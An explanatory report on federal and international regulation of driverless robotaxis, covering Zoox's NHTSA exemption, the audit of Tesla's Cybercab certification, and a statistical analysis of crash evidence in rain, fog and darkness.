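A company whose vehicle doesn't meet a standard can apply for a Part 555 exemption. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's guide, explains that the vehicle must qualify on at least one of four legal grounds and that NHTSA must find the exemption consistent with the public interest. Zoox applied in August 2025 on the ground of equivalent overall safety, which required it to show that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

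Zoox had first tried to certify its vehicle itself, and NHTSA opened an audit of that decision in 2023. In a letter to the agency, Zoox said it had certified the vehicles "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, but acknowledged that NHTSA considered hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors mandatory. In August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox a narrower exemption for demonstrations and closed the audit, and Zoox agreed to remove or cover statements that the vehicles complied.

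### What NHTSA granted Zoox

NHTSA announced the full exemption on 30 July 2026. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox can use them commercially but can't sell them to the public. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* reports that the company also needs state permits before it can charge for rides in California.

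The exemption covers parts of eight standards, which NHTSA lists in its summary of the decision. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* describes the items involved. The last column of the table shows what a car that drives by its sensors needs as the closest equivalent.

| Standard | What Zoox doesn't have to provide | Nearest equivalent for sensors |
|---|---|---|
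| 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging | Heating for lens covers |
| 104 | Windscreen wipers and washers | Washers or wipers for lenses |
| 108 | Some lighting features | Enough light for cameras at night |
| 111 | Mirrors and other aids to rear visibility | Sensors that cover the rear |
| 135 | Brake controls for a person | None |
| 201 | Sun visors | Protection from glare |
| 205 | A windscreen within certain limits on abrasion and distortion | Lens covers without scratches |
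| 208 | Airbag warning labels in the usual place | None |

NHTSA decided whether Zoox's vehicle was safe enough by comparing its equipment with that of a compliant car. For example, it considered whether the vehicle could stop in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). The agency didn't require Zoox to show that its software drives as well as a person. NHTSA wrote in its decision that there are "no performance requirements" for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption.

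This leaves a large gap in the test. A car might be able to brake from 45 mph in 50 m and still hit a pedestrian in fog because it detected them only 30 m away. Its brakes would be as good as a compliant car's, so comparing the equipment wouldn't reveal the problem.

NHTSA addresses the software through conditions on the exemption. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, "but we still want to make sure" that the automated driving system operates appropriately (Carrier Management, 2026). Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on roads, keep its remote operators in the United States, and publish maps of where its vehicles run.

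Baker Donelson adds that Zoox must send monthly reports on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and disengagements (when the automated driving system stops driving). After a crash, it must provide data, video and any police report within a set time. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times. If NHTSA identifies an imminent danger, it can order every vehicle to stop operating, and Zoox must be able to carry out that order.

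These reports could become some of the best evidence on driverless cars in poor visibility if Zoox records the weather and light for each event. It would also help if NHTSA published them. Readers can't learn much about fog from a monthly total of disengagements unless they can compare it with the number of miles driven in fog.

### Whose view the rules protect

Five of the eight standards in the table help a driver see out of the car. NHTSA had good reason to waive those requirements, since a car with no human driver doesn't need a clear windscreen. But rain, ice and glare also impair cameras and lidar, and no federal standard makes a company protect a robotaxi's sensors as it must protect a driver's view. Standard 104, for example, requires wipers that can make at least 45 strokes a minute, but nobody has set a comparable minimum for lens washers.

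The exemption doesn't seem to fill this gap. Neither NHTSA's summary nor Baker Donelson's account of the conditions includes a requirement to clean, heat or check the sensors. Companies have their own reasons to fit washers, and Tesla has fitted them to its robotaxis. A rule would set a minimum standard, such as requiring a car to restore a clear image within five seconds of a splash of mud, or slow down until it has.

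Zoox apparently has a weather limit, since the law firm Baker Donelson lists "no operation in adverse weather" among its restrictions. NHTSA's short summary doesn't mention the limit, so for now the only source for it is the firm's reading of the decision. If the firm is right, this rule is stricter than any in Waymo's California operating domain, which includes all rain and fog.

Zoox doesn't define "adverse". If the word covers light fog, Zoox would have to suspend its San Francisco service on many summer mornings, but if it covers only conditions dangerous enough for an official warning, the service would seldom have to stop. The limit might not have applied to the incident behind Zoox's recall, because smoke from a burning building isn't weather.

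NHTSA sets Zoox's limits in documents called Operational Authorizations, which it can update and expand as the technology matures, without starting again. This suits a company that is still learning what its cars can do. NHTSA could therefore loosen Zoox's weather limit over the next two years, but outsiders will be able to judge whether that is justified only if the agency publishes its evidence.

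The strictest federal conditions now apply to one of the smallest fleets. Waymo has more than 4,000 cars, but they keep their manual controls and don't need an exemption, so NHTSA has had no opportunity to attach such conditions to them. Tesla certified the Cybercab itself and has no exemption either. If weather limits and monthly reports make sense for driverless cars in fog, they make just as much sense for Waymo and Tesla.

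### The dispute over the Cybercab

Tesla began commercial Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. It told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit dated 3 September and announced it the next day. The opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimated that the audit covered 1,000 vehicles, of which only a small number were in service.

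This kind of audit examines a company's paperwork and engineering data, and opening one doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a violation. A week later, the agency went further and issued a Special Order requiring Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). An officer who signs a false answer could face prison. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*, failing to answer fully could cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, a single violation would take more than 13 years to reach the cap, so the daily fine is not much of a threat to a company of Tesla's size.

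Tesla's reasoning isn't public. NHTSA's questions point to two arguments that the company might be making.

One argument is that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver. A carmaker only has to certify a vehicle to the standards that apply to it, and NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards didn't. A brake pedal is there to let a driver stop the car, so if there is no driver, the pedal requirement arguably doesn't apply. On this reading, Tesla would still have to meet the parts of the braking standard that make sense for any car, such as stopping distance.

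The wording of Standard 135 is a serious problem for that argument. It requires that the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", and NHTSA has said publicly that a company couldn't certify a car to that standard without one. The agency has also proposed changing the rule for cars with automated driving systems, which would hardly be necessary if the current rule didn't apply to them. In a 2022 rule, NHTSA wrote that further changes would "likely be necessary" before a company could sell a vehicle that only an automated driving system can drive, unless the company had an exemption.

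Tesla could instead have attached temporary controls to the car, certified it with them in place, and then removed them. NHTSA asks about this possibility, and about how removing the controls would fit with the law against making required safety equipment inoperative. Tesla would have needed to attach a pedal only if the standards require one, and in that case it would have to explain why it could remove the pedal before putting the car into service.

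Critics doubt that any version of the argument will work. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told IBTimes Australia that he didn't think a "reasonable interpretation" could make the Cybercab compliant. Philip Koopman expected Tesla to try a "creative interpretation" and keep its cars on the road during the years regulators might take to resolve the matter.

Rob Grant, a former executive at the robotaxi developer Cruise, thinks the Zoox decision helps Tesla. He told Axios that NHTSA had put on record that the performance of an automated driving system isn't a central part of meeting the standards, so doubts about its cameras shouldn't prevent Tesla from certifying the car. He seems to be right about the cameras, but the decision doesn't help Tesla with the brake pedal, since Zoox needed an exemption from the requirement to have one.

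Tesla had until 30 September to answer the Special Order. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla answered, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version was a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential. Some of the file may well contain trade secrets, but Tesla's interpretation of a public rule seems less likely to be one. While that interpretation stays secret, outsiders cannot test the argument or learn whether other companies could use it.

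NHTSA had not announced a result by early December. Meanwhile, Tesla has opened Cybercab rides in Dallas and invited customers to buy the car. Between 10 October and 27 November, the number of Cybercabs on the Texas register rose by 788, or about 16 a day. At that pace, Tesla would use up a year's allowance of 2,500 exempt vehicles in about five months, which may be one reason it hasn't applied for an exemption. Another may be that Zoox's exemption doesn't allow sales to the public.

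If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab doesn't comply, the existing cars won't necessarily be off the road for good. An interim rule announced with the Zoox decision allows an exemption to cover vehicles that a company built before receiving it. Tesla could therefore apply late and keep at least some of its fleet, probably with reporting conditions like Zoox's. The audit is about equipment and certification. In its Special Order, NHTSA also asks for the Cybercab's limits on speed, area and time of day, but a ruling in Tesla's favour wouldn't show that the car's sensors work in fog.

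### New federal rules

NHTSA is already rewriting the standards that Zoox and Tesla have struggled with. Abraham reports in *Tesla’s Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* that the agency has begun eight rulemakings in the past year, on subjects including brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes.

NHTSA published its brake proposal on 26 June 2026 and later extended the comment period. Primary Ignition doesn't expect the change to take effect before 2028. Another proposal, from earlier in 2026, would no longer require cars without manual controls to meet the rules on windscreen wiping and defrosting. PolicyRisk's *Zoox Begs for Break on Self-Driving Car Safety Rules* reports that this second change would take effect about six months after NHTSA completes the rule.

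Together, the proposals would let a company build a car like Zoox's without an exemption. That would save a lot of paperwork, but NHTSA would lose the legal route it used to attach conditions to Zoox. Unless new rules on automated driving arrive first, a company could deploy any number of such cars with no federal weather limit and no monthly reports.

Those new rules are some way off. NHTSA is funding a three-year programme with the SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, a group linked to SAE International, to develop the first performance standards for automated vehicles. In the interview carried by Carrier Management, Morrison said he expected NHTSA to finish its first standards for these systems before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. A three-year programme that began in mid-2026 would finish a few months later, so to meet that date the agency would have to write its rules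 before all the work was complete.

A useful standard for poor visibility would include tests as well as general duties. For example, NHTSA could require a car to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing in fog of a given density, or to slow down enough to stop within the distance at which it detects them. It could also block a camera or dim its image during a test and measure how long the car takes to respond. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway Safety, a campaign group, told Axios that there is "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. That overlooks some evidence about Waymo's crash rates, but her criticism is fair for fog, for which no regulator has set a test of this kind.

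Congress has considered a similar approach for commercial vehicles such as lorries. The draft BUILD 250 Act would require manufacturers to document a safety case explaining how their systems recognize the boundaries of their operational design domain and reach a minimal risk condition. Baker Donelson reports that efforts in Congress appear to have stalled.

### State and foreign rules

In the United States, the federal government regulates how companies build driverless cars, and states regulate how companies use them on their roads. Britain and the European Union have laws specifically for automated vehicles, and many countries apply a United Nations regulation for Level 3 systems. The table compares what these rules require on operating limits and safe stopping.

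| Rules | Operating limits | Safe stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The company confirms that its cars can obey traffic law and meet federal standards; the state sets no weather limits | The car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails |
| California | The company describes its domain and certifies that its cars can't drive themselves outside it | The company explains how a car reaches a minimal risk condition when it leaves its domain |
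| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorizes a vehicle for particular places and circumstances | Detailed requirements come in later regulations; the full system is due in 2027 |
| UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 systems | The car must detect conditions that shorten its sensor range and compensate for them | The car stops by itself if the driver doesn't take over |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for driverless vehicles | The system must recognize the limits of its domain, including weather and light | The system must carry out a safe stop when it reaches those limits |

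Texas relies most on what the company says about its own cars. It also requires the cars to comply with federal standards, so a federal finding against the Cybercab could threaten Tesla's permission to run it there. California asks for more detail before it issues a permit, but a company faces few restrictions if it declares an operating domain with no weather limits, as Waymo nearly has.

The UN regulation comes closest to protecting the sensors' view. The manufacturer must declare how far the system can detect, and the system must respond if the weather reduces that distance. The regulation's examples are refusing to switch on, handing control back to the driver, and slowing down. Of these, a robotaxi already moving with nobody in the driver's seat can only slow down, so a version for driverless cars would also have to cover where the car stops.

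The EU's rules apply that idea to cars without a driver, and an authority has to approve the system before a company can use it. The rules also limit how many cars a mistake could affect. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, a Vietnamese report, says a company can register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each model a year in the EU. In November, Tesla's head of production in Germany said the company aims to build a million Cybercabs a year near Berlin from 2029.

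## Whether testing and crash records show safety in poor visibility

No American regulator requires driverless cars to pass a test in fog, so the evidence comes mostly from the companies' own testing and from crash records. Two industry standards help sort this evidence.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. A camera pointing at a low sun, for example, may work as designed and still not show a pedestrian. In the standard's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off unsafe behaviour because of a limit in the system's design. Developers have to test known triggering conditions and search for unknown ones. Before June 2026, Zoox presumably didn't know that the heavy smoke behind its recall was a trigger. Afterwards it could reproduce the smoke and test against it.

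UL 4600, an American standard that Philip Koopman helped to write, covers the whole safety case. A safety case for fog might begin with the claim that the car won't hit a pedestrian it could reasonably have avoided. The company would then need evidence that the car identifies when its detection range has shrunk, slows down to match, and still detects a person in dark clothing within its stopping distance. UL 4600 sets out what the argument has to cover but doesn't set a pass mark, such as a minimum detection range. A company could follow it and still set its own thresholds too low, so it matters who reviews the case. The standard calls for independent assessment, but no federal rule requires companies to follow the standard.

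### From simulated fog to empty seats

Simulation is the cheapest way to test known triggering conditions. Engineers can add a pedestrian to a recording of a junction and rerun it with every combination of 50 fog densities and 20 sun positions, which makes 1,000 versions, without endangering anyone. The results depend on how closely the simulated sensors match real ones. FogDrive leaves fog out of its radar data on purpose, but a developer could leave out a film of water on the lens by accident. Simulation is also a poor way to find triggers that nobody has thought to include.

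Fog and rain chambers use real water and real sensors, and engineers can hold the visibility steady across repeated tests. The chambers are often only a few tens of metres long, but thicker fog partly makes up for that. By the earlier formula, a pedestrian 30 m away in 50 m visibility keeps the same share of their contrast as one 60 m away in 100 m visibility, about 17%. However, the nearer pedestrian looks twice as tall and covers four times as many pixels, so the chamber test is easier unless the engineers use a half-size dummy. Chambers this short also leave no room to drive at 45 mph.

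On a closed track, the whole car can approach a dummy at full speed, but the number of runs limits what the test can show. If a car fails a fraction p of the time, its chance of passing n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 100 runs without a failure therefore rule out a failure rate above about 3%, and 300 rule out one above about 1%. These figures apply only to the fog, speed and dummy used in the test.

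Supervised driving on public roads also tests the software in conditions that nobody planned. But the person in the driver's seat prevents some crashes, so the crash rate measures the software and the driver together. Driverless miles are better evidence because nobody on board can correct a mistake, which is also why a company needs good results from the other methods before it removes the driver.

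### What the companies publish

Waymo, Zoox and Tesla do not appear to publish how often their cars detect a pedestrian in simulated or artificial fog. Waymo describes its bad-weather testing in general terms. Waymo and Zoox have published detailed descriptions of their crashes, while Tesla was still redacting all of its descriptions in February 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Zoox's monthly reports to NHTSA under its exemption could show more if the agency releases them.

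Tesla compiled *Article 39*, a set of studies of supervised driving, to support European approval of FSD (Supervised). Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to the software. On fixed routes in six cities, the cars completed more than 230,000 "scenario tests" with no safety-critical events, and passed 98.9% of those at roundabouts and 99.7% of those at pedestrian crossings.

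Tesla splits the fixed-route results by weather and time of day, so they come closer than most public figures to a test of one system in different conditions. But each scenario test is a single encounter with a feature such as a traffic light or a crossing, and a test at a crossing in the rain may not include a pedestrian. Tesla's collection also includes track tests and videos of driving in rain, snow and low visibility without driver intervention. A video is good evidence that the car managed the drive once, but a company naturally picks drives that went well.

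Tesla's figures for its customers' cars cover nearly 2 billion miles in 2025. Major collisions were 40 to 69% less frequent with FSD (Supervised) than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for weather, light or traffic, and that drivers choose when to use the software. If owners tend to switch it off when snow starts, any crashes that follow are counted under manual driving. The comparison therefore can't show how well the software works in snow.

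Outsiders can check only some of this evidence. European authorities can question the studies before approving the system. In the United States, companies have to report crashes to NHTSA on a form that covers weather and lighting, but they don't have to report how many miles they drive in each condition. Only the company can therefore turn the number of crashes in fog into a rate per mile. NHTSA's audit of the Cybercab concerns its certification, not its crash record.

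### Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles

In October 2026, Tesla released a Robotaxi Safety Report covering 22 January to 18 October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, which took its figures from the company's own page, reports that Tesla's cars drove 3.1 million miles with no employee on board, including 862,000 at night and 113,000 in rain. The company counted no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. It estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. TecnoAndroid gives the same figures, and the totals for the six cities add up to 3,112,541 miles.

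As AutoGuide points out, Tesla's total excludes miles with a safety monitor on board and miles in the Cybercabs that have steering wheels. It also excludes the Bay Area, where every car has a driver. These exclusions make sense in a report about driverless cars. Tesla did include crashes in which a remote operator was helping or driving.

Tesla's count of injuries covers only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. As an example of a crash it excluded, Tesla describes a vehicle that hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, sending someone to hospital. Excluding that crash is reasonable if Tesla also leaves out similar crashes when it estimates how many a human driver would cause.

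Another case is harder to explain. In September, a Tesla Model Y drove over a pothole near roadworks in Dallas at about 29 mph, according to a federal crash report summarized in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. One of the two riders alleged that they had sought medical care, and the report lists a minor injury with hospitalization. If there was no safety monitor on board, the incident seems to belong in Tesla's count. Tesla may have left it out because it doesn't regard driving over a pothole as a collision, or because it doesn't accept the rider's claim.

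Injury counts can also change later. EVXL reports that Tesla revised a July 2025 crash report five months after the crash to add minor injuries and a hospital visit.

One extra injury wouldn't overturn Tesla's overall result. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate and 9.1 are expected, the chance of having none is e^(−9.1), or about 1 in 9,000, and the chance of having at most one is about 1 in 900. So if Tesla's benchmark is fair, its driverless cars have probably injured people less often than human drivers would have on the same trips.

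That is much better evidence than Tesla had in July, when it claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Live in the Future, a little-known website, calculated that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of the same result. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis of federal filings, also reports that Tesla's driverless cars had about three crashes a month from May to July, so "zero notable incidents" did not mean zero crashes.

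The evidence on pedestrians and cyclists is still weak. Tesla estimated that human drivers would hit an average of only 0.52 of them over all 3.1 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 59% chance of hitting none. These are the people a car is most likely to fail to detect in fog or darkness.

Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers can depend heavily on the benchmark. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles of Tesla's earlier service in Austin, most of it with safety monitors. Tesla's figure for American drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate about four times as high. With a benchmark of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, it would be nearly nine times as high. Neither comparison is fair to Tesla, because a robotaxi company has to report bumps that most drivers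 would never report to the police.

### 113,000 miles in rain

Tesla's report is unusual in giving a separate mileage for rain, which makes it possible to test the claim of safety in that condition. Tesla's estimate of 9.1 human injury crashes in 3.11 million miles works out at 2.92 per million. Suppose that this rate also holds in rain. Human drivers would then have caused

0.113 × 2.92 ≈ 0.33

injury crashes over Tesla's rain miles. The chance of having none is e^(−0.33), or about 72%. An average human driver would therefore probably have had the same perfect record.

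The rule of three gives 3/0.113, or about 27 per million miles, as the highest injury rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence. That is roughly nine times the human rate. The table applies the same method to Tesla's other driving. The last row assumes that rain was as common at night as during the day, because Tesla didn't give a figure for driving in rain at night.

| Driving | Miles | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of none at that rate | Upper bound per million miles |
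|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.11 million | 9.1 | 0.01% | 1.0 |
| Night | 862,000 | 2.5 | 8% | 3.5 |
| Rain | 113,000 | 0.33 | 72% | 27 |
| Rain at night | 31,000 | 0.09 | 91% | 96 |

Tesla would need about 1 million rain miles without an injury, nine times what it had in October, to show with 95% confidence that its injury rate in rain is below the human rate. A car twice as safe as a human driver would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without injuring anyone, so Tesla would probably need several million rain miles, with a few injuries among them, to show that it is safer.

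Rain made up 3.6% of total miles in October, and at that share the fleet would have to drive about 28 million miles to accumulate 1 million in rain. On 2 December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving. The counter on Tesla's safety page showed about 3.6 million driverless miles on 25 October, so to reach 10 million without supervised miles, the fleet would have had to average 167,000 a day, a little over twice its pace in late October. That is possible, because the Texas fleet roughly doubled over those weeks and Tesla began running cars all night. Even so, 10 million miles would include only about 360,000 in rain.

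The human rate is probably not the same in rain, but correcting for that would still leave the result as weak evidence of safety. If human drivers cause 50% more injury crashes per mile in rain, the expected number rises to 0.5, and the chance of no injury crashes is still 61%. Tesla would then need about 680,000 injury-free rain miles.

The weather category is also broad. It presumably counts both drizzle on a quiet street and a downpour as rain, though only the downpour seriously tests the cameras. The published breakdown has no figure for fog, smoke or low sun, so readers cannot make even this rough calculation for those conditions.

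The night figures are closer to being useful, since Tesla was only about 160,000 miles short of the million it needed. But the service had not yet begun running all night, so most of those miles were in the evening, when streets can be well lit. The benchmark is also harder to trust at night. Waymo (2023) found that its cars in San Francisco met 65% fewer pedestrians and 85% fewer cyclists late at night. It also cited studies suggesting that people crash less often at night but die at a higher rate, probably because of alcohol, tiredness and speeding. Because software is unaffected by alcohol and tiredness, a robotaxi could be safer than the average human driver at night but still worse than a sober, alert one at spotting a pedestrian in the dark.

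### Waymo's larger record

Waymo has far more driving to analyse, with over 200 million autonomous miles by December 2026. The best independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. It reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers included only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, so that minor bumps would not skew the comparison.

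Waymo's own studies show larger reductions in more serious crashes. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver on board) with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo has continued the comparison on a public website, using human benchmarks for surface streets and updating it in step with federal crash reporting. By September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

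It is reasonable to believe that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers overall, because an independent study and the company's own research both found a difference in that direction. But the main figures combine all weather and light conditions. Kusano and colleagues divided their results by type of crash, such as collisions with pedestrians or at junctions, so their results don't show how the cars did in fog. A fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still do badly in a small part of its driving, as in the earlier example of a fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers in fog.

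Waymo has probably driven enough miles to show how safe its cars are in rain and fog. If rain made up 3.6% of its driving, the same share as Tesla's, Waymo would have about 7 million rain miles. Even if fog made up only 0.5%, it would have about 1 million fog miles. The human crash rate in fog would be hard to estimate, but outsiders could test Waymo's claim that it can handle rain and fog if it published its mileage and crashes for each kind of weather.

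IIHS president David Harkey said that the present system of data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". He was commenting on a study favourable to Waymo, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to driverless cars.

### Eight Cybercab crashes

By November 2026, federal records listed eight Cybercab crashes from August and September. AutoGuide reports that Tesla filed four of them under automated driving, all in Austin at 5 mph or less and without injuries. In August, one Cybercab went into a big water-filled pothole in a car park with a safety monitor aboard. In September, a car backed into another at a car park exit, and a pickup truck hit a third from behind in traffic. A fourth, carrying a passenger, drove over a raised concrete edge and a pavement and dropped off a kerb at up to 3 mph.

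The pothole is the most relevant of these to perception in bad weather. Water hides the bottom of a hole, so a camera can't easily tell a shallow puddle from a deep one. A human driver often can't either, but may remember the hole from a dry day or avoid the puddle to be safe. The mistake caused no injuries at 5 mph, but a similar one at 45 mph could damage a wheel or throw the car off course. However, the filing doesn't show what the Cybercab detected. The car may have recognized the water and driven in anyway, as a Waymo did in San Antonio.

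The other four are the driver-assistance crashes mentioned earlier, with test drivers on board. Two caused minor injuries. The fastest happened at 53 mph, on a highway in Philadelphia at about 10 p.m. Darkness might have contributed, but Tesla redacted its descriptions of all four, so nobody outside the company and NHTSA can tell.

Eight crashes are too few to judge the Cybercab's performance in any weather, and the number of miles the cars drove isn't public. The larger set of Tesla robotaxi filings is a little more informative. Motorhead counts 43 crashes by the end of September, 24 of them driverless. Driverless crashes rose, with nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was also growing quickly. Across all 43 crashes, the highest speed before the crash was 29 mph and the median was 1 mph, according to UA.News. Many of the cars were stopped or nearly stopped, and someone else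 hit some of them.

### How avoiding bad weather improves a record

Tesla's driverless cars mostly keep to slower streets, which limits what their record can show about faster roads. On a wet road in fog that cuts the detection range to 30 m, a car doing 25 mph could stop for an obstacle, but a car doing 45 mph would hit it. A million injury-free miles at 25 mph would therefore be weak evidence that the same cameras were good enough at 45 mph.

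Avoiding bad weather has a similar effect. Suppose a fleet causes one injury crash per million miles in clear weather and ten per million in fog, and fog makes up 2% of its driving. Its overall rate is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18

per million miles. If the company keeps its cars in the depot whenever there is fog, the rate falls to 1. The record has improved by 15%, although the cars are no better at driving in fog. The comparison with human drivers becomes more flattering too, because the human average still includes people who had to drive to work in the fog.

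A company can legitimately pause its service in dangerous weather. Supporters of stated limits ask for this, and the passengers avoid a real danger, at least if they stay at home. But the company should not use the resulting improvement in its crash record to argue that its cars can handle fog. When Waymo closed its Bay Area service on 23 November, its parked cars could not crash, so their record doesn't show how safely they would have driven in the storm.

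The storm five days earlier did test Waymo's cars, and at least five got stranded on flooded streets. A stranded car may never hit anything, so an event like this may not affect the crash rate. Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) makes a similar point about cars that block ambulances or pass school buses. It proposes that federal performance standards require a company to demonstrate what its car does when the car's confidence drops.

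Companies could also collect better evidence from the bad weather their cars fail to avoid. Each time a car encounters fog, the company could record the visibility, how long the car took to detect the fog, how much it slowed down and where it stopped. An independent reviewer could then judge whether it had responded safely. These encounters are much more common than injuries, so they would provide useful results sooner. If a fleet's cars encountered fog 300 times in a winter and responded safely every time, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1% in similar fog. Cars in the same fog bank might all succeed or all fail, so the 300 encounters would need to come from many different mornings.
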